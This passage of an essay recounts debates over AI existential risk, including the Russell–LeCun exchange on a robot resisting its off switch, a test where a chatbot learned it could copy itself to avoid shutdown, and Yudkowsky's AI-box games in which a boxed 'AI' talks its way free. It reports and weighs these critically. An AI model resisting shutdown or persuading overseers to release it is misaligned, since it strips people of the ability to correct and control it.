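Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they would fight back. This is true of a weak robot, as the second row shows. But if the robot becomes powerful enough to reduce its risk of failure below 1 percent, it will attack, even though its goal hasn't changed.

LeCun relied mostly on safeguards like the penalty in the third row. He said people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without such safeguards, and compared this to building cars without brakes. The penalty stops the robot from harming anyone, but not from blocking its off switch by other means. Zador had himself suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around the switch instead of killing people, and Russell replied that this was one of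 the things he was trying to prevent. The designers would need another penalty for blocking the switch, and then one for every other way of avoiding being switched off.

LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of a single errand, but a robot that has to bring coffee every morning would still have one.

Russell argued that people already gave powerful systems the wrong objectives. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook once chose what to show people by maximising clicks but had since stopped. Russell wrote that this "makes my point for me", because Facebook had stopped only after finding that the objective was wrong. LeCun found the story unremarkable, since people had noticed the bad effects and corrected them. Facebook's experience supports both men. Its engineers had chosen a bad objective, and they could change it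 because the software did nothing to prevent them.

LeCun went further and said that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell wrote in reply that nobody designed climate change as a threat, but fossil-fuel companies pursued profit, foresaw the warming decades in advance and defeated attempts to stop them. This is a good counterexample to LeCun's claim if climate change is serious enough to count as an existential threat. It is less useful as a model of AI, because the companies are made up of people, and governments could have regulated them.

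The last safeguard LeCun proposed was a second machine built only to stop the first. Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning researcher in Montreal acting as a mediator, saw a technical problem with a related proposal, that one AI could set the objectives of another. In a generative adversarial network, one neural network makes images and another classifies them as real or fake. If the second network stops learning, the first tends to settle on a single kind of image that the second wrongly classifies as real, a weakness that Hibbard's happiness recogniser shared.

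By the end LeCun thought everyone accepted that nobody can predict all the effects of an objective, and that people must therefore be able to change it and must do so when bad effects appear. He thought the disagreement might be over the risk of someone accidentally building a powerful machine with a bad objective that was "(somehow) un-modifiable". By Russell's argument, this could happen because the coffee robot has as much reason to resist a new objective as to resist being switched off. LeCun's remedy works only if the machine lets people change its objective, and Russell's proposal to make machines uncertain of people's wishes was meant to ensure that it would.

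Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. If failure killed everyone, a 0.1 percent chance of it would mean an expected loss of about eight million lives. LeCun thought such discussions premature. He wrote that without even the beginnings of a design for an intelligent autonomous machine, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019) led with that remark and told its readers that the experts were debating whether AI would "rise up and murder us all".

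*Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, a later assessment on the AI Alignment Forum, doubted that anyone had significantly changed their mind. Researchers have since studied the question through experiments. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) describes a test in which researchers instructed a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs. They then let it read an email saying that the company had dropped that aim and would shut it down, along with information about how it might copy itself to another server. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had become alarmed in 2023, concluded that such systems "want to survive like we do".

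When the magazine questioned this, Hinton fell back on Russell's kind of argument, that an intelligent agent able to set its own subgoals will realise it has to survive. The argument is sound for an agent with a strong goal, and it makes the comparison with human wants unnecessary. But the researchers had supplied the strong goal, the threat and the means of escape. Their test is evidence that a model can make the inference when people lay it out, but it is little evidence of how often a model would make it in ordinary use.

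### Pinker's case against alarm

The psychologist Steven Pinker brought LeCun's argument to more readers in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In an extract published in Popular Science as *We’re told to fear robots*, he attacked the idea of intelligence as a "wish-granting potion" that some beings have more of than others. He thought the fear of a robot uprising came from confusing intelligence with a will to power. He also teased Musk and Hawking for warning against AI while Musk made self-driving cars and Hawking spoke through a computer.

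Pinker also argued against the kind of disaster that Russell feared. He thought it absurd that engineers would give a machine control of the planet without testing it, or that a machine brilliant enough to take over would be too stupid to understand what people meant by an instruction. He considered balancing several goals at once to be part of intelligence.

His point about testing is the stronger one, because engineers do test dangerous machines, and a fault in a weak system usually shows up before anyone builds a strong one. It is less reassuring if a machine behaves well in tests only because it can't yet do anything else, like the coffee robot that doesn't fight because it still expects to lose. His point about stupidity repeats Hibbard's reply to Yudkowsky and leaves the same gap, because a machine can understand an instruction without having a reason to follow it.

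### Labels

In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual "Luddite Award" to alarmists about AI, with Musk and Hawking in mind. The original Luddites broke machines that threatened their living. The label fitted Musk badly, since he owned companies that built advanced machines and had just helped to found OpenAI, but it made a request for safety research sound like opposition to technology.

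The alarmed also had labels for their opponents. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell grouped some responses under the heading "Denial", and some people spoke of AI risk "deniers", a word that recalls those who reject climate science. But the evidence for AI catastrophe was not as well established as the evidence for global warming. In a LessWrong thread about another of Etzioni's articles, one reader attributed his opinion to "motivated cognition" and refused to believe that a smart person could hold it without an enormous blind spot. Another reader pointed out that Etzioni had co-written a widely read paper on AI safety in 1994.

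"Doomer" used to mean someone who expected civilisation to collapse when oil ran short. Around 2022 and 2023 it became a common name on Twitter for anyone who thought AI might cause human extinction, whether they put the chance at 5 percent or 95. LeCun preferred to attack the idea itself, calling the threat "preposterously ridiculous" in June 2023 (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*).

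### AI ethics and AI safety

Many critics considered the warnings harmful as well as wrong, because they drew attention away from other problems. Lanier had said they distracted from killer drones and unpaid translators, and LeCun and Zador had said the same about weapons, lost jobs and inequality. By 2023 the dispute had become one between two groups who both thought AI was dangerous. Researchers in AI ethics mostly study harms that current systems cause, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Those in AI safety tend to study how more capable systems might escape human control.

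In another open letter, published in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited a paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. Gebru had left Google in a dispute over that paper. She, Bender and two of their co-authors objected that the letter described imaginary future minds and ignored what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers, taking other people's data, producing a flood of synthetic text and images, and concentrating power. They also criticised longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority, which they regarded as the ideology behind the letter.

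The quarrel is partly about who is to blame. If a company uses a working machine to underpay or spy on people, making the machine obey the company more reliably won't help those people. Hibbard made much the same point to Yudkowsky in 2003, warning that the owners of powerful machines would choose the machines' values.

In other cases the two groups are looking at the same fault. During the Facebook debate, Russell mentioned Jacky Alciné, a Black programmer. In 2015, Google's software had labelled photographs of Alciné and a friend as gorillas. Engineers had trained the software to make as few errors as possible, which treats every error as equally bad. People care much more about some errors than others, and the objective left that out, just as the farm machine's objective left out the river.

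The charge of distraction is also a factual claim, and attention to one danger doesn't necessarily reduce attention to another. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported in 2025 that reading about existential risk did not make people less concerned about AI's immediate harms. But their experiment measured readers' opinions. Lawmakers' time and research money are more limited than readers' concern, and the ethics researchers had reason to worry about who would get them.

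### More than two camps

Newspapers and broadcasters often presented one expert from each side. In 2023 an Al Jazeera programme interviewed Jaan Tallinn about the threat to humanity and then, as Semafor's *Jaron Lanier* (2023) announced, turned to Lanier for "a totally different take". This format shows audiences that experts disagree but makes it hard to tell what they disagree about.

The writer Ramez Naam had listed AI researchers who were not worried about AI risk. In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander replied with *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, which listed eminent researchers who were. But he did not think the two lists amounted to an ordinary scientific controversy. As he read them, both sides mostly agreed that nobody should panic or ban AI research and that a few people could start on the safety problems, with the sceptics emphasising the first point and the worried the second.

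Alexander's description fits the signatories of the 2015 letter better than it fits Yudkowsky or Lanier. It also fits several people in the Facebook debate. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, was more optimistic than Russell about giving machines human values but considered it a research problem that people had to solve. Bengio agreed with LeCun that *Terminator* scenarios misled the public, and with Russell that it wasn't too early to start work. He also worried that a person or company might deliberately use a powerful AI to take power, a risk neither of them had stressed.

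### The 2023 statement and the Munk debate

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement declaring that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It drew this support despite naming extinction, whereas the 2015 letter had won broad support by speaking of pitfalls.

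The sentence left out how likely extinction was and what to do about it, so people who disagreed about both could sign. Some critics suspected the executives of exaggerating their products' power or hoping for rules that would keep out competitors. The executives' motives may well have been mixed, but commercial interest does not explain the signatures of Hinton, who had just left Google, or Bengio, a university professor.

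Three weeks later, on 22 June, Bengio and Tegmark debated LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in Toronto. The motion was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023). Von Wendt (2023) compared the speakers' positions in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. He sided openly with Bengio and Tegmark, but his comparison shows that LeCun's and Mitchell's positions had little in common.

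| Question | LeCun | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|
| Is superhuman AI possible in the foreseeable future? | Yes, though important elements are missing | No |
| Why won't it seek power? | People will make it docile | AI has no will of its own |
| Why won't its goals go wrong? | Intelligence is generally beneficial | It would be smart enough to understand what people really want |
| What is wrong with worrying? | Excessive caution stifles innovation | It takes attention from present harms |

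The motion allowed only yes or no, so it put LeCun and Mitchell on the same team, although in this report's terms he was an optimist and she was a sceptic. Mitchell thought machines would remain below human level for a long time, in which case nobody yet needed the safeguards that LeCun was promising. If LeCun was right about the machines, Mitchell had much less reason for calm.

Even the alarmed side's numbers were easy to confuse. Von Wendt first reported that Bengio put the existential risk at 10 to 50 percent. Bengio wrote to him to explain that the figure was for the chance of superhuman AI, and that he had got it by asking for a show of hands from researchers at a workshop.

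Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it, and 92 percent said they might change their minds. The voting system then failed, so the organisers collected the final votes by email. This time 64 percent supported the motion and 36 percent opposed it, and Munk Debates declared LeCun and Mitchell the winners because opinion had moved three points in their direction. Nobody has reported how many people answered the email. Even if 1,000 randomly chosen members of the audience had voted each time, chance could easily have moved the result by three points. People who answer an email are also not a random sample.

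Munk Debates (2023) also announced that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their minds. The votes can't show that, because they measure only the net change. If 20 percent had switched to opposing the motion and 17 percent to supporting it, the result would have been the same.

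## How did the forums shape the debate?

The forums' rules affected which objections readers saw and how long an argument could go on. The audience at the Munk debate could vote on the motion but had no say in who spoke or for how long. Readers of LessWrong vote on every post and comment, and the site hides comments that get enough downvotes. The SL4 mailing list had no voting, but Yudkowsky ran it and could remove people from it.

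| Venue | Who could post | Who could end an argument | Did readers vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Science* | Authors the editors accepted | The editors | No |
| SL4 | Subscribers | Yudkowsky | No |
| Overcoming Bias | Hanson, Yudkowsky and other contributors, with comments from readers | The people who ran the blog | No |
| LessWrong | Registered members | Moderators, including Yudkowsky, and to some extent the voters | Yes |

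Samuel's reply to Wiener appeared in *Science* four months after the original article. On SL4, Yudkowsky answered Hibbard's critique of his institute the next day, and the two could continue for as long as they liked. The email lists also overlapped. When Hibbard wrote to Yudkowsky in June 2006, he sent the same message to SL4 and three other lists, so Yudkowsky's control of SL4 did not extend to the whole audience. This freedom also led to repetition. In 2011, when LessWrong was about a thousand times as active as SL4, a former member proposed closing SL4 and recalled repetition and a lack of moderation as two of its main faults.

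### The AI-box wagers

People on these lists often suggested keeping a superintelligent AI in a "box", a sealed computer that could communicate with its makers only by text. Yudkowsky thought the AI would persuade someone to release it, and others answered that they could always say no. In 2002 he offered to play the AI against people who held that view, with his opponent as the gatekeeper who decides whether to let it out. They would talk in a private online chat for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper if the AI stayed in the box.

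Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March, for $10, and David McFadzean in July, for $20. Both let Yudkowsky, who played the AI, out of the box. Yudkowsky (2002) then announced the games to the Extropians list in *AI-Box Experiments*. He said that McFadzean held out for about four hours, and that gatekeepers were obliged to listen for only two.

The players had agreed beforehand only on the minimum time and on secrecy. Yudkowsky wrote a fuller set of rules after the second game and said he had already followed the ones that applied to him. The person playing the AI could not offer real money or make real threats. A release counted only if the gatekeeper chose it voluntarily, so tricking him into typing the wrong words did not count. The gatekeeper could not leave before the time was up or make demands that nobody could simulate. If he asked for a cure for cancer, the other player could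 declare that the AI had supplied one. But he could ignore every argument, drop out of character or keep refusing, and his interpretation of the rules was final.

Michael Wiik, a reader of the Extropians list, called the protocol ridiculous because the person playing the AI could lie, even when promising to follow the rules. Yudkowsky replied that cheating would not help him without the gatekeeper's consent, since only the gatekeeper could announce a release. He said the games were meant to show people they were wrong to claim that nothing could convince them. One honest result is enough for that, because a gatekeeper who was sure he would refuse and then released the AI was mistaken about himself. It takes much more evidence to show that most people would give in, or that boxes are useless.

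When another reader asked for the transcripts, Yudkowsky said he would rather not have everyone read them and decide that they "wouldn't have been convinced by that". The worry is reasonable, since people easily feel immune to an argument aimed at somebody else. But secrecy stopped readers from checking whether the gatekeepers had given in for a reason that would apply to a real AI. Ron Garret later objected on LessWrong that people had only the gatekeeper's word for the result and could not rule out a conspiracy. Justin Corwin, another SL4 member, ran his own AI-box games and did publish part of a transcript.

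Hal Finney, one of the Extropians, was fascinated by the results but asked Yudkowsky how committed the gatekeepers had really been. They had said they were firmly committed, but Finney wondered what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds. He proposed that other people question the gatekeeper in public beforehand and give him reasons to keep the AI in. Yudkowsky promised to suggest this the next time he set up a game.

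Colin Hales, another reader, told Yudkowsky that an AI would need experience of people to understand its guard well enough to argue its way out, so such an AI would never have been in the box. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but expected others to propose using a larger box, or training the AI in the open and sealing it off afterwards. Hales's objection applies well to language models, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing before anyone has to decide how far to isolate them.

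Yudkowsky accepted only gatekeepers who advocated keeping AI in a box and said they could not imagine how even a superhuman AI would persuade them. This made his two wins a stronger reply to those people. It also meant the gatekeepers were volunteers who already followed the subject and were willing to spend an evening on it, so they may have been easier or harder to persuade than an uninterested security guard.

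Yudkowsky later played three more games against gatekeepers who offered to pay thousands of dollars if they let him out. They seemed to him more curious than convinced, but the money tempted him. He beat Carl Shulman, lost to Russell Wallace and D. Alex, and then stopped because he disliked who he became when he was losing.

That made three wins in five games. Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, the result would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. One LessWrong reader argued that five games could still be informative, because if people gave in only 1 percent of the time, the chance of three or more wins in five would be about 1 in 100,000. The calculation is sound, but it assumes that the gatekeepers were honest and typical, and readers had questioned both assumptions.

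Shulman suggested that he might have cared less about the money than the two gatekeepers who won. Yudkowsky did win both low-stakes games and lose two of the three high-stakes ones, but if the stakes made no difference, both losses would still fall among the high-stakes games 30 percent of the time. Shulman thought the losses counted against collusion, since Yudkowsky would probably not have risked playing for large sums if he had faked his earlier wins. The losses also counted against the idea that he was irresistibly persuasive.

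Shulman still supported boxes after letting the AI out, so a gatekeeper's decision in the game did not show that he had changed his mind. He said that nearly everyone he had asked at the institute and at FHI also favoured some kind of confinement. Another LessWrong member replied that a box with even a 1 percent chance of failure was not secure. If an AI has a 1 percent chance of talking its way out in each conversation, it has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 conversations. Shulman answered that the AI's makers could reduce the number of attempts, for example by designing it not to risk punishment for such a small chance of escape. That would help, but it would require some control over the AI's motives, and people had hoped a box would make such control unnecessary.

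Yudkowsky described the results of his experiment as "strictly anecdotal evidence". When a reader planned a role-playing version, Yudkowsky asked him to label it as role-playing, because players in a game want both sides to have a fair chance, whereas in his experiment it would have been a valid result if the AI had no chance at all.

### Loosemore's removal from SL4

Richard Loosemore had argued for years that the institute was worrying about the wrong kind of machine, but the quarrel that led to his removal was about psychology. In May 2006 Yudkowsky posted part of a book chapter to SL4. It described an experiment in which people read about Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who was active in political causes as a student, and then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many choose the second, which cannot be right because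 every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

Loosemore (2006), in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, disputed the usual explanation of people's answers to the Linda problem. He thought that in ordinary conversation people would take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she was a bank teller and not a feminist. If so, they were giving a sensible answer to a different question.

By 25 August the argument had shifted to whether Loosemore was competent to discuss the experiment. Yudkowsky told him that psychologists had refuted his explanation many times and that he should read the literature. Loosemore named several psychologists he had talked to or thought would sympathise with him. Yudkowsky looked up two of them, found no papers by either on heuristics and biases, and concluded that Loosemore did not know the field existed. He told the list that Loosemore was "still rather ignorant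 and rather unaware of it".

The following evening Loosemore began resending his old messages to the list as *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006). There were at least nine parts, and Part 9 went out less than four minutes after Part 2. Yudkowsky then banned him and closed the subject.

Loosemore said he had offered to accept the judgement of an outside expert, whom anyone on the list could propose, and that Yudkowsky banned him only after that. He also accused Yudkowsky of taking his words out of context. Yudkowsky's reason for the ban was that Loosemore had been dishonest, a charge that Muehlhauser repeated in 2012. As one LessWrong reader understood it, Yudkowsky inferred that Loosemore was lying about being a cognitive scientist because he did not recognise a well-known kind of experiment. The reader thought this was a poor inference, because people forget obvious things in heated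 arguments and some cognitive scientists are incompetent.

Another reader found it obnoxious to ask for an adjudicator in a scientific argument, but thought it worse for someone to ban his own opponent. He was right about the ban, but an adjudicator was a better idea than he thought, because psychologists had already used one for this same problem. In 2001 Daniel Kahneman, who had helped devise the Linda experiment, and his critic Ralph Hertwig tested their disagreement together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Mellers was also one of the people Loosemore had named and Yudkowsky had not looked up.

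List members remembered the affair differently. One said that Loosemore had disagreed often and undiplomatically but was obviously not a troll, and that Yudkowsky had dismissed him instead of dealing with his arguments. He added that traffic on SL4 fell for months, probably because most members were disgusted. Another thought that Yudkowsky had been basically right but that the ban was out of proportion, since he had let a different member waste people's time with the same misunderstanding for years. The fall in traffic is weak evidence, since people also leave lists when they tire of quarrels.

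### Votes and hidden comments

LessWrong members raise or lower one another's "karma" by voting on what they write. In 2012 the site hid comments with a score below −3 by default, though readers could click to see them or change the setting. It also limited how often people with negative karma could post. Members could cast unlimited upvotes but only four downvotes for each point of karma they had. One regular member with 9,072 points could therefore cast 36,288 downvotes, while one critic of the site said he needed 413 more points before he could cast any.

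The limit made it hard for a newcomer to vote down everyone he disliked. It also gave most of the power to hide comments to people whose writing the community already approved of. A single score also doesn't distinguish a bad comment from a controversial one. A comment with 10 votes for and 14 against has the same score as one with none for and 4 against, and the site would hide both.

Yudkowsky could still delete posts. One member had threatened to respond to any censorship by increasing the risk of human extinction by 0.0001 percent, and claimed to have done so after Yudkowsky deleted a post. The member described the reaction in a post called *How to lose 100 karma in 6 hours*. The lost karma is poor evidence that the community punished dissent, because a threat like that would be unpopular almost anywhere. Some other members also disliked the deletions, and one wrote that they made the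 community look paranoid and so harmed its cause.

In April 2012 Loosemore again complained of censorship, writing on Facebook that he had joined a LessWrong discussion of consciousness and that all his comments had gone into the trash within 24 hours of Yudkowsky taking an interest. Muehlhauser replied that members had voted the comments down and the site had collapsed them, but nobody had removed them. He said he had strongly disagreed with Yudkowsky on the site himself and received many upvotes. He called Loosemore's complaint misleading to the point of dishonesty and linked to the 2006 ban. Loosemore compared the downvotes to members of Congress shouting down a colleague.

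Muehlhauser was right about what had happened to the comments. Loosemore's comparison exaggerates, since a reader could open a hidden comment with one click, but it is partly fair because people rarely open comments that others have marked as worthless. Muehlhauser also brought up the ban, which made it harder for Loosemore to get a hearing on the new subject. Muehlhauser later said he regretted raising it.

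The philosopher David Chalmers, whose argument about consciousness Yudkowsky had been criticising, took part in the same discussion. By Loosemore's account, Chalmers also said that Yudkowsky had misunderstood the argument, and the site did not hide his comments. Muehlhauser explained that members had found them valuable even where they disagreed. The two cases are fairly comparable because both people made a similar complaint about the same essay. But Chalmers had the advantage of explaining his own argument, and members may have been responding to his tone or reputation.

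### Karnofsky and the less established critics

In May 2012, a month after the quarrel on Facebook, Karnofsky published his case against donating to the institute. It became LessWrong's most popular post up to that time. Muehlhauser conceded several of its points in the comments, and Yudkowsky replied to one of the points in a long separate post.

Loosemore also commented, agreeing with Karnofsky and repeating his objection that the institute assumed an unlikely kind of machine. He said that the alternative might be very stable and therefore safe. He then described the ban and years of what he considered personal attacks, and called the institute a "cult-like community in which dissent is ruthlessly suppressed". He predicted that votes would make his comment almost invisible.

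Readers asked him why Karnofsky's post was so popular if LessWrong suppressed dissent. He said he had never claimed it suppressed all dissent, and that people were polite to Karnofsky because the institute wanted the money he controlled. Another reader answered that there was no reason to think the institute's staff had cast even a tenth of the votes, and that plenty of members did not support donating to the institute.

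This answer addresses the money but not Karnofsky's standing, which could influence people who had nothing to gain. The two men's writing also differed. Karnofsky's long post was mostly about the institute's arguments and record, while Loosemore's short comment was mostly about how people had treated him. One reader upvoted Loosemore's comment, then changed his vote because Loosemore had made serious accusations without links. Other evidence supports Loosemore. A reader who looked through his older comments found one from January that still had a score of 8, and thought somebody had since voted down a series of them regardless of content.

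One reader advised Loosemore to post a technical criticism under a false name, without mentioning his credentials or his complaints about censorship. This would have been a good test of whether his reputation was counting against him or readers disliked the argument itself.

Loosemore's comment received dozens of replies, so even if it was hidden, people did not ignore it. The replies were mostly about his conduct, the events of 2006, the definition of an ad hominem attack and the arithmetic of voting. One person asked for links to his papers on machine motivation, but hardly anyone discussed whether his alternative would be safer. Karnofsky's readers, by contrast, argued with him at length about tool AI.

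The quarrels were clearly hostile. Loosemore told one opponent that he had won the "Idiot of the Week award", and members called Loosemore a crank and a troll. But the quarrels do not show that positions moved apart, because nobody gave estimates of the danger before and after. Loosemore had already rejected the institute's picture of AI on SL4, and he still rejected it in 2012 for much the same reasons.

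### Was the community insular?

People may also have been sorting into camps. Shazeda Ahmed, who trained in information studies, and her colleagues examined the institutions that might encourage this in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in 2024 in the journal *First Monday*. An epistemic culture is the set of practices by which a group produces knowledge and decides what to accept. They describe how three ideas (effective altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible with limited resources; existential risk; and AI safety) brought several communities together. They follow the spread of these ideas through four channels:

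- web forums and career advice
- forecasts about AI
- research papers
- prize competitions

The channels can reinforce one another. For example, a student might learn about the control problem on a forum, take career advice from people she met there, and then enter a competition that some of the same people judge. If she and the judges agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same conclusion separately.

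Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to study parallel communities in depth, so they could describe how ideas spread within AI safety but not show that it was more closed than other fields. University departments also teach students, judge their papers and hire the ones they like. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, the editors of the same journal issue, who argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to constrain what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. If they are right, an independent forum has an advantage over those publications, at least while its members do not depend on the same few people for money.

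Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* credits researchers who worry about existential risk with escaping academia's baggage by building their own intellectual ecosystem, but suggests that they may have lost some of academia's strengths. The AI-box wagers illustrate both the benefit and the loss. Yudkowsky needed no grant, laboratory or editor to run them, and he could discuss the results with readers within days. But a journal's reviewers would probably have asked for more people to play the gatekeeper and an independent reader for the transcripts. A university ethics committee might have objected to his rule exempting the AI's player from the usual ethical limits on persuasion.

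Members of the community themselves accused it of insularity. One compared LessWrong with the sociologist Eileen Barker's list of warning signs in religious movements and found several matches, including that some people accepted Yudkowsky's conclusions without understanding the mathematics and that members treated certain questions, such as the existence of God, as closed. Another wondered whether the site had become dogmatic, and gave the Linda experiment as an example of Yudkowsky and his supporters refusing to change their position. Loosemore had been making that complaint when Yudkowsky banned him.

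Others replied that the community disagreed more than outsiders noticed. Muehlhauser said that Yudkowsky had suggested him as executive director despite their long and deep disagreements about matters fundamental to the institute. One LessWrong contributor thought that most outsiders deserved little attention because they made snap judgements, but that someone who took the argument apart step by step, as Chalmers had done at a conference, deserved a serious reply even if he reached the opposite conclusion. This is a sensible way to save time, but it leaves the community to decide which criticisms are serious, and a critic with a bad reputation may be dismissed before he can show that his is.

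The camps also overlapped, despite their quarrels. Goertzel had been the institute's director of research before he attacked its "Scary Idea", and Hibbard became one of its research associates after years of arguing with Yudkowsky. Even Loosemore published a chapter with Goertzel in an academic book about the singularity, though by then he and the institute's supporters could hardly discuss machine motivation without bringing up the ban.

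## Who changed their minds, and why?

Loosemore and Yudkowsky's quarrels changed neither man's views. Other people in the debate did change their minds, and several wrote down when and why. Some were persuaded by an argument, as Yudkowsky had been in his early twenties, and others by what AI systems had become able to do. Seeing a system misbehave might also change people's minds. Misbehaviour is evidence about whether powerful AI will have good goals and whether people can correct it, while new capabilities are mostly evidence about when it will arrive.

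Two people in the table have not been mentioned yet. Douglas Hofstadter is a cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a popular book about minds and machines. Alexander Turner is an AI safety researcher.

| Who | Earlier view | Later view | Stated reason | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | 2012: the Singularity Institute is a poor cause, and AGI will probably be a tool | 2016: AI risk is an outstanding cause for donors | Experts had no strong objection, and agents looked easier to build than he had thought | Correctability, then timing |
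| Hinton | Before 2023: smarter machines are 30 to 50 years away or more | May 2023: they are very close | GPT-4, and the ease with which copies share what they learn | Timing |
| Bengio | About 2019: human-level AI is decades to centuries away | August 2023: 5 to 20 years | ChatGPT and GPT-4, then reading about safety | Timing, then correctability |
| Hofstadter | 2022: GPT-3 is clueless | 2023: machines may soon eclipse people | The pace of progress | Timing |
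| Turner | 2021: optimal machines tend to seek power | 2024: this says little about trained systems | How training shapes a network | Default goals |
| MIRI | Until about 2020: research may solve the problem in time | 2024: governments must halt development | Research was too slow | Timing and correctability |
| Bengio | 2023: nobody knows how to control an AI agent | January 2026: much more hopeful | His own work on AI without goals | Correctability |

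### Karnofsky and the missing objection

When Karnofsky advised donors against giving to the Singularity Institute in 2012, he already accepted a good deal of its case. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a personal account from 2016, he recalled that his first reaction to the subject, in 2007, was that AI might transform society and that he saw no particular reason to assume its goals would be friendly. In 2010 he told readers of the GiveWell blog that he would attend that year's Singularity Summit and was open to changing his mind in either direction.

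He held back because so few experts agreed with the institute. He assumed that every important topic has a community of qualified people, and that these people must know of strong objections they weren't bothering to state. Friends of his in technical fields found tool AI a natural idea, so he guessed it was the missing objection.

Karnofsky began to doubt this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on machine learning. He learned that many of their colleagues took no interest in the institute's questions, or avoided them for fear of looking unserious, without necessarily having a reason to dismiss the danger. He had skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before it came out and thought its message was very similar to the institute's. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore it or pan it, but the book received a lot of favourable attention.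 The criticisms he saw did not convince him, and none of the AI researchers he read used his argument about tools. The Puerto Rico conference of 2015 settled the matter for him.

A calculation shows how far this could reasonably move someone. Suppose he was 80 percent sure that the experts had a strong objection. If they had one, there might be a 10 percent chance that they would not state it in response to a famous book. If they had none, there might be a 90 percent chance that he would see nothing convincing. After seeing nothing convincing, he should be only about 31 percent sure that the objection exists.

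This removes a reason for calm, but the experts may not have thought about the subject, so it isn't a reason for alarm. Karnofsky also had to judge for himself whether the book's critics were convincing. By then he was closer to its supporters, and he openly listed this among his reasons. As he came to think better of the effective altruists, he became more inclined to believe that they had thought their arguments through. He may have been right about them, but people also sort into camps by trusting the arguments of those they think well of.

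Karnofsky also had a technical reason for changing his mind. He had expected programmers to be able to see how software reached its answers, and tools to be easier to build than agents. Deep learning and reinforcement learning made him doubt both, since neural networks are hard to interpret and reinforcement learning trains a system to act. Agents later built on language models confirmed his doubts. During 2015 he also came to expect transformative AI sooner. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) summarized these changes in September 2016, and Open Philanthropy became one of the largest funders of AI safety research.

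### Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023, aged 75, and said he wanted to talk openly about the dangers of AI. According to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, he had told the company he was leaving in March, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. He had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", and AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* names GPT-4 as the reason he changed his mind. "I have suddenly switched my views," he said in another interview, quoted in Fortune (2023).

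Hinton had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain, but he now pointed out that language models have far fewer connections than a brain and yet, by his estimate, know a thousand times as much as a person (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*). Many copies of one model can also run on different computers and immediately share whatever one of them learns. Bengio took up this argument and put the rate of human speech at 39 bits a second. At that rate, someone who talked day and night for a year would convey about 1.2 billion bits, which a computer link carrying 10 billion bits a second can send in an eighth of a second. The comparison exaggerates the gap a little, because a listener gets more out of a sentence than the bits in it, but the gap is still enormous.

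Fast learning does not by itself make a machine dangerous, so Hinton also relied, as Russell did, on the argument that gaining control helps a machine achieve almost any goal. He had long doubted that people could control such machines. In 2015 he told Raffi Khatchadourian of the *New Yorker* that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, with the exception of a baby and its mother. At the time he did not expect human-level AI before 2070, and by 2023 he had changed his mind much more about the date than about control. In August 2025 he returned to the example of the baby and its mother, and proposed building machines with something like a mother's instincts towards people.

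Bengio had also encountered the argument early. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he wrote in August 2023 that he had read a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible* before it was published in 2019. He understood the argument intellectually but did not take in what it meant for his career. He thought that human-level AI was too far off to worry about, and that it would probably work so differently from current systems that nobody could design safety mechanisms for it yet.

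When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it performed, and GPT-4 was better still at reasoning. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had made this progress mostly with more computing power, longer training and better or more data. He had argued in his papers that deliberate reasoning needed ingredients that neural networks lacked, and he had spent over two years on a way to supply them. If scale alone was already improving reasoning, and his method might supply what was still missing, human-level AI could be near. He now estimated, with 90 percent confidence, that it would take 5 to 20 years.

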